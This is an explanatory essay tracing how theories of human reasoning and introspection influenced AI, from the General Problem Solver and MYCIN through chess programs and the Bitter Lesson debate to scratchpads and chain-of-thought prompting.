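# How ideas about human reasoning shaped AI reasoning methods, and where they misled

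## What people can report about their thinking, and how a language model writes

Reasoning methods in artificial intelligence (AI) make a computer program work through a problem in steps before it answers. Researchers have often based these methods on ideas about how people think: that we think aloud, have a fast and a slow mode of thought, deliberate, reflect and talk to ourselves. Most of these methods now run on language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. The text a model writes between the question and its final answer is its reasoning trace, though researchers dispute whether it should be called "reasoning".

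Whether any such method helps the program get more answers right is a different question from whether it works for the reason the human comparison suggests, though the two are easily confused. A model might well answer more accurately after writing out some steps even if those steps poorly describe how it reached the answer.

Many of the ideas are folk theories of reasoning, meaning everyday or popularised beliefs about how people think, which people hold because they feel right and which nobody has tested in quite that form. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper on training people to observe their own minds, points out that people have lay theories of how their minds work and can use them to infer what went on in their heads without any conscious access to it. Folk theories can still be true, and several of these began as careful psychological claims that applied only under certain conditions,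 but AI researchers adopted them without those conditions. Thinking aloud is one example, as psychologists had already argued at length about how far to trust a person's account of their own thinking.

### Explaining a choice afterwards

People fluently answer questions like "Why did you take that job?", and social scientists have long used the answers as evidence. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that such answers mostly do not come from introspection, the observation of one's own mental processes. In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey in a store, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality, and then why they had chosen that pair.

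The four pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look. The researchers found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence choices through the smell of the garments. In a companion survey with four different nightgowns, 378 people also tended to favor the items further to the right.

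Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people explain their own responses, they judge which causes are plausible rather than remember the process that produced the response. Their sense of what is plausible comes largely from their culture. For example, knit, sheerness and weave seem more plausible reasons for liking stockings than their position on a table. On this account, people can be right about why they responded as they did only when the true cause happens to be plausible.

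If people explain themselves from general theories, as this account holds, then an outsider with the same theories should do just as well. In an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, participants read the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect the ratings. For intelligence, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and observers' guesses 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did neither better nor worse. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence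 of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

The stocking study is weaker than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks (2014) objected in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that shoppers may have examined the stockings one after another from left to right. Position would then correlate with the choice without causing it, and a shopper who denied its influence would have been correct. Nisbett and Wilson had partly conceded this when they guessed that people were "shopping around" and holding off on the garments they saw first. They also allowed that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

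It is also unclear what question the shoppers were answering. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes a shopper who gives her actual reason for choosing the right-hand pair, that it looks brightest to her, although that impression is mistaken. Another shopper might hear "why?" as a request to justify her choice rather than explain what caused it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, argues that the study asked about the causes of a decision, when the proper object of introspection is the deciding itself. Because of these objections, the study of 52 shoppers is not enough to establish that people don't reliably know what caused their choices, though the objections don't show that people do.

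A better test came in 2025, when Morris, Carlson and colleagues applied the outsider rule with modern tools in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, with nine attributes for each option, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. Reported and fitted weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Observers who saw the same choices and earned money for accuracy did worse. The choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films. Decision scientists whom the team asked beforehand had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes, on average.

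However, around half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is not hard to report, although the correlations stayed at 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded. The instructions also told participants from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and Nisbett and Wilson had said that their studies could not rule out accurate reports under such conditions. The two sets of results seem to me compatible with the view that people can often report how they weighed considerations in front of them, but are much worse at detecting an influence they had no reason to suspect.

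### Speaking thoughts as they occur

Ericsson and Simon wrote the most influential reply, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), which accepted the experimental results but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. They argued that speaking one's thoughts during a task is a different activity from explaining them later. Herbert Simon had a stake in the question because he had helped build the General Problem Solver, an early AI program informed by transcripts of people thinking aloud.

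They argue that people can report only what is in short-term memory, which holds the few items they are attending to at the moment. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 mentally holds in turn the 7, a carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and so on up to 765, and can say each one as it comes. Someone who adds 3 and 4 has no intermediate steps to report, because the answer comes directly from long-term memory. When practice makes a step automatic, it no longer passes through short-term memory, so the person can no longer report it.

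Ericsson and Simon then sorted verbal reports into three levels, according to how much extra work the speaker must do to produce the words.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect on the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speaks thoughts that are already in words | Saying the intermediate results of a multiplication | None |
| 2 | Puts images or other wordless thoughts into words | Describing shapes while comparing them | Slower, but the same course |
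| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for every move in a puzzle | The course itself may change |

A think-aloud protocol, the record of what a person says while solving a problem, should stay at the first two levels. The evidence that Ericsson and Simon collected mostly supported this. In one experiment on telling letter patterns apart, 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. In another, on sorting cards, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. At level 3, having to explain changed how people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for each move found shorter solutions and did better on a harder version afterwards.

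On this view, we should expect the failures in Nisbett and Wilson's review. Researchers questioned people after the event and often invited them to theorise. Some questions were about how a person would have reacted under other conditions, which the person could not have remembered. Ericsson and Simon admitted that they could only speculate about what those participants had attended to at the time. But the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest, because Nisbett and Wilson also held that people know their current focus of attention, their plans and the intermediate results of their thinking.

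Real thinking aloud does not sound much like an explanation. In a later restatement, *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) give examples of what people say while multiplying 24 by 36: "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see," "seven twenty". The fragments show how far the person has got, but leave out a good deal. Ericsson and Simon treated such talk as data that a theory of the underlying process has to account for, like reaction times or eye movements, rather than as a direct view of the mind.

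Ericsson and Simon's claim that thinking aloud leaves thought unchanged has held up fairly well, with exceptions. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers mentally. The loss on addition was foreseeable because speaking competes with holding partial sums in memory, but the gain on gambles was unexpected because that task met Ericsson and Simon's conditions for thought to be unaffected. Only six students supplied the data for each combination of task and method, so the effect sizes are uncertain. Reports that students gave after each problem contained substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks.

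Most think-aloud studies have been small because researchers had to transcribe and code the speech by hand. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, used speech recognition and language models instead. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and kept 4,947 usable trials. On matching problems, people who thought aloud succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 53% for a silent group of 60, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also took about seven seconds longer. The same problems were hard for both groups. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour. Their coding scheme assumes that players search through possible states of the game, so the resulting search graphs cannot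 independently confirm that people reason by searching.

*Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* uses an even larger collection, which pairs 44,038 transcripts with choices between risky options. Language models that analysed the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models did. The transcripts therefore contain information about what people will choose, but this does not show that they record how people chose.

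Psychological research supports using what people say as evidence of their thinking when they speak during the task, report their thoughts without explaining them, and say only what already has their attention. The popular view leaves out these conditions and is just that people's words show their reasoning.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may be several. Each model has a fixed list of possible tokens, often a hundred thousand or more. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token on the list. A simple program picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, and adds it to the end of the text. The process then repeats with the longer text.

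One run of the network, which produces one token, is a forward pass. The network converts the tokens so far into long lists of numbers and sends these through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier positions in the text and then transforms the result, using parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted. The output of the last layer gives the probabilities for the next token. For a question q, the probability that the model writes the tokens t1, t2, t3 is

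P(t1 | q) × P(t2 | q, t1) × P(t3 | q, t1, t2)

where the bar means "given". Each token moves to the right of the bar once the model has written it, and from then on it is input in the same way as the question.

A language model uses the same number of layers for every token. A network with 10 billion parameters that uses all of them on each pass performs very roughly 20 billion arithmetic operations per token, whether the next token is "the" or the first digit of a difficult product. A longer text adds some work, because the model draws on more earlier positions, but it does not add layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out, the model cannot complete it in one pass, although it may have learned the answer or a shortcut.

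Writing gets around this limit. In the 17 × 45 example, a model that must answer at once has a single pass in which to choose the first token of the answer. If it first writes that 7 × 45 is 315 and 10 × 45 is 450, later passes can use those numbers as text, and only an addition remains. A trace of 1,000 tokens gives the model 1,000 more passes before the answer. Later passes can also use internal numbers that the network computed at earlier positions. But in the standard design, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only through the choice of a token.

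A model writing out its steps is only partly like a person thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon could compare people who talked with silent controls because, in their account, the 315 sits in short-term memory whether or not the person says it. Stopping a model from writing also removes the passes that the writing would have brought, so a silent model no longer does the same computation. The style of the text doesn't show how the model reached its answer either. Models learn to write from human text, which contains far more finished explanations than fragments like "carry the 2", and a trace can read like a careful account while leaving out what determined the answer.

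A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long reasoning trace before it answers. An ordinary model may write out steps if the user asks for them, but a reasoning model does so by default and may use thousands of tokens on a hard problem. Both kinds of model generally work the same way, producing one token per forward pass, and differ mainly in their training.

Much of that training is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers and ignores the content of the trace. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with tests. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in successful attempts become more probable and those in failed attempts less so. In the simplest versions, every token in a successful attempt gets equal credit, including those in wrong turns, and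 a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not the trace accurately describes the model's computation. Developers often combine this with other rewards, such as one for keeping the trace in a single language.

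## Early programs built from people's accounts of their thinking

In the 1950s, researchers were already turning people's accounts of their thinking into programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wanted to explain the human mind by building programs that solve problems as people do. In August 1956 their first such program, the Logic Theorist, proved a theorem from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical basis of mathematics. The program used rules of thumb to choose which steps to try instead of working through all of them. Newell, Simon and Shaw still had to find out whether people look for proofs in the same way.

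### The General Problem Solver

Simon (1997) wrote in *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his late colleague, that a single step of thought may last only a few hundred milliseconds and that there were few ways to collect data while someone was working on a problem. From early 1957, the team therefore had people think aloud as they solved problems. Psychologists had discarded introspection as unreliable half a century before, so the team had to show that thinking aloud was different. Ericsson and Simon published their defence of the method in 1980, after researchers had been using it to build programs for more than twenty years.

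The transcripts showed that the Logic Theorist was a poor model of people. According to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), people were more directed by their goal than the program was, and chose steps by how much each would help them reach it from their current position. In the summer of 1957 Newell and Simon worked out the details from the transcript of one person solving logic problems, and called the method means-ends analysis. The solver compares the current situation with the goal, finds a difference, and recalls an operator, an action that usually reduces that kind of difference. The solver then applies the operator and compares again. If the operator can't be applied yet, the solver sets a new goal of making it possible to apply.

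Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a trip from a university in Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. The biggest difference is the distance, over 2,000 miles, and the operator that best reduces it is a commercial flight. However, the traveller is not at an airport and has no ticket, so the new goal is to be at the airport with a ticket. The operators for that are buying a ticket and taking a cab, which make the flight possible. When the situation is compared with the original goal again after the flight, the only difference left is the short distance from the Californian airport to the office, which calls for another cab.

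The General Problem Solver (GPS), which the team began in 1957, carried out this procedure on a computer. It was "general" because the procedure was separate from the description of the task. To give GPS a new kind of problem, a programmer described the possible situations, the operators, and which operators reduce which differences. The programmer therefore did much of the thinking in advance, such as deciding that a journey depends on tickets and locations and not on the colour of the suitcase.

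Newell and Simon coded the protocols by hand, step by step, to compare a person's path through a problem with the program's. They found several mismatches. People working on logic problems would briefly ignore the details of a rule while judging whether it might be useful, then go back and fill them in. The original GPS could not do this. A later version planned in outline first, but it never switched between outline and detail as flexibly as people did.

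Puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit, caused a different problem for GPS. A person who knows that D is 5 can see that D + D makes 10, so T must be 0. Many choices in these puzzles depended on small pieces of knowledge like this, relevant only at that moment, and had little to do with the distance from the goal. GPS also tended to go deeper into one subgoal after another, and its top level could not regain control.

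GPS was partly wrong as a theory of human thinking, and we know this mainly because its designers checked it. Means-ends analysis worked well as engineering and became a standard part of programs that plan sequences of actions. The citation for the 1975 Turing Award, printed with Newell and Simon's lecture (1976), lists means-ends analysis and heuristic search (search guided by rules of thumb) among their contributions to AI, and lists their theories of human problem solving separately, as psychology. Nearly fifty years later, Tree of Thoughts, a search method for language models, cited their work as a starting point.

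### Asking experts for their rules

To describe how people solved the letter puzzles, Newell and Simon wrote each piece of knowledge as an if-then rule that applies whenever its condition holds. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum heard Newell lecture on such rules at Stanford in 1967 and adopted the format for DENDRAL, a chemistry program. DENDRAL was the forerunner of expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying many rules.

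The builders of expert systems had a different idea of human intelligence from the one behind GPS. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) argued that general problem solvers were too weak for difficult practical work, and that people are also weak outside their own specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. If an expert's ability comes mostly from specialist knowledge, the way to build a capable program is to get that knowledge from the expert.

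Asking experts for their knowledge turned out not to be enough. Feigenbaum wrote that much of what experts know is private because they are unable to state it, not because they are unwilling. He said of the typical expert, "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." He still thought that an engineer could uncover this knowledge by taking the expert through many specific cases.

His example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests at a medical centre in San Francisco. Engineers and a lung specialist worked through 100 cases and produced 55 rules, none of which was in any textbook. The specialist was sometimes surprised or frustrated because the rules had gaps and contradictions, or led logically to a wrong diagnosis. The whole project took under 50 hours of the specialist's time. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with the human ones between about 90%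 and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to match. These figures measure agreement with human diagnosis, so they cannot show whether PUFF would have repeated a human mistake.

*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the team behind the medical program MYCIN, describes the routine in more detail. The expert proposes a rule, the engineer adds it and reruns old cases to see whether anything has broken, and the expert then tries new cases until something goes wrong. Then they start again. Some experts needed to see similar rules before they could say how strongly a new piece of evidence counted, and sometimes an expert had to understand the program's workings to know what a rule would do. The team had assumed that experts could write rules without either.

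Interviews with experts produced only a first draft of an expert system, although people often describe these systems as the recorded knowledge of experts. Much of the rest came from experts noticing that the program had got a case wrong, which they could do without knowing how they would have reached the right answer themselves.

### What MYCIN's explanations left out

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on diagnosing and treating infections. Its designers wanted it to explain itself, so a doctor could respond to any of its questions by typing WHY. In one consultation the program asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY three times, and each time the program printed a rule. The rules showed that the answer would help settle whether the patient was immunosuppressed. That would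 help settle whether the patient had received steroids, and steroid use was evidence about which bacteria were causing the meningitis.

These answers correctly identified the rules the program was using. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, discovered how much knowledge the rules left out when he tried to teach medical students with them. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* sorted the missing knowledge into support, strategy and structure.

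A rule's support is the reason it is true. One MYCIN rule barred the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but the program did not contain this reason. Wallis and Shortliffe gave another example, a rule for choosing two drugs together that omitted the fact that they work better in combination.

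Strategy is the reason for doing things in a particular order. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in. If a student asked why the program had raised one possibility before another, the true answer was often that somebody had entered that rule earlier. In other cases the order had a medical reason, which the rule's author had used but not written down. For example, the program established that the infection was meningitis before it checked whether bacteria were the cause, but its rules did not include the reason for that order.

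Structure is how findings and diseases fit into broader categories. MYCIN had rules about *E. coli*, but its rules did not include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Clancey reports that when asked for the missing reasons, doctors very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they had consciously taken. He thought that experienced doctors no longer went through the steps between evidence and conclusion because those steps were the same in case after case. This is an observation from working with doctors and not an experiment, but it fits Ericsson and Simon's claim that people cannot report a step once practice has made it automatic.

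Adding the reasons to the program as extra steps would not necessarily have made it diagnose better or more like a doctor. Clancey thought that doctors mostly use causal principles to check a diagnosis they have already made, or as a fallback when they are stuck. A program that always reasoned through the causes would be inefficient and would often need facts that nobody could confirm, such as the route an organism took through the body. Even a false explanation can be useful. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists later discredited this explanation, but it still helps people remember the rule.

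MYCIN's team talked about its rules as though they were the contents of experts' heads, even though Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that a system giving advice need not be a psychological model. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later decided the label should have said that the rules were the team's representations of what three named doctors knew. The engineers had thought they were passing on the doctors' knowledge unchanged, but they had been working with the doctors to build new models of medicine.

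### Names that beg the question

Clancey's label is an example of a habit that the AI researcher Drew McDermott had attacked in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). McDermott argued that a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what they ought to demonstrate. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's explains that they describe what the programmer would like the program to do, not what it does.

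McDermott proposed testing a program by replacing its suggestive names with meaningless ones and seeing whether it still looks impressive. The essay *Truly Part of You* repeats one of his examples, in which a program represents the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking a symbol called HAPPINESS to another called STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program runs exactly as before, but it now contains only the claim that HAPPINESS is a G1073. MYCIN would likewise have given the same advice with G0412 in place of *E. coli* throughout.

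Renaming a program's parts changes only what readers are inclined to believe about it, so the test can show that readers were persuaded by a name, but not that the program lacks understanding. Deciding that requires other evidence. Despite its grand name, GPS has better evidence than most programs of its time, because Newell and Simon compared its steps with the steps people took, and the result of that comparison does not depend on what they called the parts.

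Agre (1997), who trained in AI at MIT and then became a social scientist, was more forgiving. He agreed that symbols such as REASON, DECIDE and GOAL are at best suggestive of what people do when they reason or decide. But he thought the objection "it isn't really reasoning" can miss the point, because AI researchers expect any mechanism to prove inadequate eventually, and value it for exposing problems and sharpening their ideas for the next one. That seems a fair defence of borrowing ideas from psychology, but it relies on researchers noticing when a mechanism is inadequate. McDermott worried that a flattering name makes this harder, above all for the person who chose it.

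### Two ways to play chess

Researchers could use chess to compare human-like methods with others because the results are easy to score. A chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves. A brute-force search, which considers every legal move, has to examine 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or about 810,000, positions to look four moves ahead, two for each side. A selective search that considers only the three most promising moves each time has to examine 81. Selective search seems closer to what good human players do, but it fails whenever the best move is not among the three it considers.

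Newell, Shaw and Simon chose selective search for NSS, the chess program they wrote in 1957 and 1958. It used goals and cues in the position to decide which moves deserved attention. It was not a strong player, and critics of AI liked to mention that a ten-year-old had once beaten it. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that attempts to simulate human thought had run into growing difficulties after some simple early successes. Simon replied that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of NSS, which was to show that highly selective search could produce intelligent behaviour in a complex task.

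Simon's reply is reasonable in that a program can lose to a child and still be a fair model of how people choose moves, since people lose to children too. But his reply doesn't help anyone who wants to build a winning program, and the programs that won took the other approach. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive, deep search on specialized hardware.

Newell himself contributed to the brute-force side. He had noticed that only 4,000 to 5,000 different legal moves can arise in chess, which was too many to store in 1958. Laird and Rosenbloom describe how a chance discussion of that number twenty years later led engineers to build HI-TECH, a chess machine that put every move into hardware and checked them in parallel.

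### "The Bitter Lesson" and a reply

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, took the chess result as one instance of a general pattern. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, claimed that the same thing had happened repeatedly over 70 years:

1. Researchers build human knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
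3. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses much more computation for search and learning.

Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computing has fallen exponentially. During a single research project the available computation hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, which favours whichever method can use it. Sutton admits that a program could in principle use both human knowledge and more computation. In practice, he says, time spent on one takes time away from the other, and programs full of human knowledge are more complicated and harder to scale up.

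Besides chess, he cites the board game Go, where researchers spent years trying to use human knowledge to avoid search. Go programs succeeded only when they combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced methods that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features. He concludes that programs built on "how we think we think" lose out in the long run.

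That conclusion is broader than his evidence supports. Someone can know how the vocal tract produces speech without having any view on how people think. Only some of his cases, most clearly chess, involve programs modelled on human reasoning. He also chose examples that fit, and "the long run" has no fixed length, so a defender can always say that a human-inspired method that still leads today has not been overtaken yet. Search is also one of the two methods he recommends, and Newell and Simon developed their version of it while trying to imitate people. An idea taken from human thinking can evidently survive if it is general enough to make use of more computation.

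Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, published his reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), within a week. His main objection was that successful AI systems still depended on human ideas. Image-labelling networks work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose each network's structure and training method, and they label the examples. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such a system succeeds without human knowledge, because its designers have only put that knowledge somewhere else.

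Brooks also thought that leaving knowledge out led to mistakes. People see that a stop sign is red under almost any light, but one network without this ability misread a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. His remaining objections were about the resources that learning systems required. They needed up to billions of examples where a person might need a handful, and only very large companies could afford to train many of them. The growth in computing power was slowing, and a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for its computing, compared with 20 for a human brain. He concluded that using ever more computation was not a sustainable way to make progress.

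His last point has not held up. Since 2019, developers have used far more computation and built much more capable systems with it, although the costs he complained about have also grown. His argument about where the human ideas go has held up better. Sutton concedes part of it when he says that modern vision networks keep a few built-in notions about images. The two disagree mostly about how much such notions matter.

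Suppose a researcher makes a program follow a fixed routine taken from human problem solving, such as making a plan, carrying it out and checking the result. Sutton's argument implies that the routine will help at first and then lose to a system that has more computation and has learned its own method. Brooks's argument implies that the winning system will still contain human ideas, in its design, its training data and the tasks its developers chose to reward. Researchers could test who is right in a given case by removing the human-inspired part, giving both versions more and more computation, and seeing whether the gap in performance closes. If it does, Brooks would want to know whether the developers had put the same idea back in through the training data.

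## Thinking aloud becomes the scratchpad and the chain of thought

Engineers who built expert systems had to draw out an expert's reasoning one case at a time. In school mathematics, the steps are already on paper because teachers make pupils show their work. From 2017, researchers used written steps like these to get better answers from neural networks.

### Worked solutions and game dialogues

*Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) presented a dataset of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a rationale, a short written derivation of the answer. About a third of the problems were practice questions for exams such as the GMAT, and online workers wrote the rest. The team described rationales as "what examiners require from students in order to demonstrate understanding".

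They also had a practical reason for using rationales. Suppose a program has to find the probability of drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards. Going straight to the answer, 1/221, takes a long series of hidden operations, which the program will rarely find by trial and error. The rationale provides intermediate results: there are 1,326 ways to draw two cards, 6 of them give two kings, and 6/1326 is 1/221. The program then only has to find the few operations that lead from one result to the next.

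Their system got 36.4% of 250 test problems right. Ordinary networks trained on the same rationales got between 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing among five options. Those networks also wrote a rationale before choosing, so producing text that looked like a worked solution was not enough. Their system also had 22 built-in operations that did the arithmetic as it wrote. Even so, most of the problems it solved needed only one or two operations.

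Three years later, people found that a much larger network could do some of this without special machinery. Many were hobbyists using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, directly or through a text adventure game called AI Dungeon. *NN Inner Monologue*, a history of the technique on the website Gwern.net, dates the discovery to July 2020. Users noticed that GPT-3 got most simple multiplication problems wrong, but could often solve them if they set up a dialogue in which a game character worked through the problem step by step.

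*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), from the following February, supports this account. It credits early demonstrations to a Twitter user and to the blogger Zachary Robertson. Robertson's post, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. One copy of the model took the first number from the list and another kept the running total, though it struggled with large sums. A person chose each question and therefore did some of the problem solving, as a reader pointed out in a comment.

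Reynolds and McDonell thought that a fixed phrase could often replace the human guide. They reasoned that people taking a test have scratch paper or at least their working memory, while a model that must answer at once has a single forward pass. But they warned against treating GPT-3 as a person. Its output reflects the many ways anyone might continue a text, so they used their knowledge of people to predict which openings would lead to a worked solution. However, they measured only translation, and in one of their printed examples, with f(x) = x × x, GPT-3 split the problem into steps as asked but found that f(f(3)) is 27 instead of 81.

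Gamers on the forum 4chan deserve credit for showing what an off-the-shelf model could do, but Ling and colleagues had used written steps three years before them. The later methods also involved training that no player could have carried out. Both facts count against the 2026 argument by Reisner, a journalist at The Atlantic, that the AI industry is just copying a trick the gamers invented.

### The scratchpad

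Nye, Andreassen and colleagues noted in *Show Your Work* (2021) that language models could write a computer program but often could not work out what it would output. They suggested that this was at least partly because the model had to do the whole calculation in one forward pass.

Their remedy was a scratchpad, a space in which they trained the model to write intermediate results before its answer. To teach it to add 29 and 57, they wrote out the schoolbook method as text:

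| Digits still to add | Answer so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 | | 0 |
| 2 + 5 | 6 | 1 |
| | 8 6 | 0 |

The model then gives 86 as its answer. Each line needs only one column of addition, and the model can read the carry from the text when it writes the next line. Nye and colleagues also expected small errors to build up less, because the model has to write a definite digit at each step. They expected people to be able to read the scratchpad to see where a calculation went wrong.

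The researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. The models learned to add only if they had a scratchpad and were above a certain size. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, longer than any in training, models with a scratchpad improved as they got larger, while those without one failed completely.

The next task was to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, with a scratchpad that listed the value of each term before the total. The scratchpad raised a large model's accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1% when the prompt (the text the model is given to continue) contained only four solved examples. It raised a smaller model's accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7% when the model was fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task) with 10,000 examples.

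The scratchpad did not help in every case. Fine-tuned models correctly predicted the output of simple artificial programs 41.5% of the time with a scratchpad and 20% without. On programs written by people, with only 374 tasks to train on, the scratchpad model scored 5% and the direct one 10%. The scratchpad model did better only when the team added more training data. A model that uses a scratchpad also has to learn to write the steps, and it can make a mistake in any line it adds.

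People already do schoolbook addition on paper, so they can write down the procedure without introspection. The scratchpad used a human method for calculating, and its success did not depend on any belief about how people think.

### The chain of thought

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from a belief about human reasoning. "Consider one's own thought process", they write, when solving a word problem with several steps. In their example, Jane has 10 flowers left after giving 2 to her mother, then 7 after giving 3 to her father. They wanted language models to generate similar text. They acknowledged that this text resembled a solution, but called it a "chain of thought" because it "mimics a step-by-step thought process" and because solutions usually come after the answer.

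The passage appeals to introspection and cites no psychology. The flowers example is also much tidier than the fragments people say when they think aloud, and it reads like an explanation for somebody else. But Wei and colleagues also had a computational reason, much like the one behind the scratchpad. A chain of thought lets a model use more computation on problems that need more steps.

The method requires no training. The user puts a few solved problems in the prompt, each with a question, a chain of thought and an answer, and adds the new question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. A standard prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt first explains that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new question is about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. After the standard prompt, the model answered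 27. After the chain-of-thought prompt, the same model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps and were hard for language models at the time. With eight examples, the score of Google's largest model, PaLM, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, according to figures reprinted in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task and combined with a second model that checked its answers. Scores on single-step problems rose very little or fell, as one would expect if the benefit comes from splitting a problem up.

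Gains on the arithmetic tests appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with standard prompts. *NN Inner Monologue* suggests why size matters. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the answer, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. For five steps, that is 59% when p is 90% and 95% when p is 99%. Writing out the steps may therefore help little until a model can carry out each one reliably.

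Wei and colleagues said that a chain of thought improves a model's answers and also provides "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", which suggests how it might have reached an answer and where it went wrong. They qualified this in the same sentence, noting that "fully characterizing a model's computations that support an answer remains an open question".

The test scores support the first promise. For the second, the team read 50 chains that had led to correct answers and found that 48 were logically and mathematically sound. Of 50 that had led to wrong answers, 46% were almost correct. So the chains were usually good arguments for correct answers and often showed a reader where the reasoning behind a wrong one failed. But a good argument can differ from the computation that produced the answer, so the check could not establish faithfulness, the degree to which a chain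 reflects what determined the answer.

Wei and colleagues' results also give little reason to prefer the word "thought" to "solution". Terser chains, modelled on written solutions, beat standard prompts by a wide margin. Worked examples taken from GSM8K also beat them by a wide margin, and performed about as well as the team's own examples. The team concluded that success didn't depend on a particular style of language, although a control in which the model wrote only dots did no better than standard prompting.

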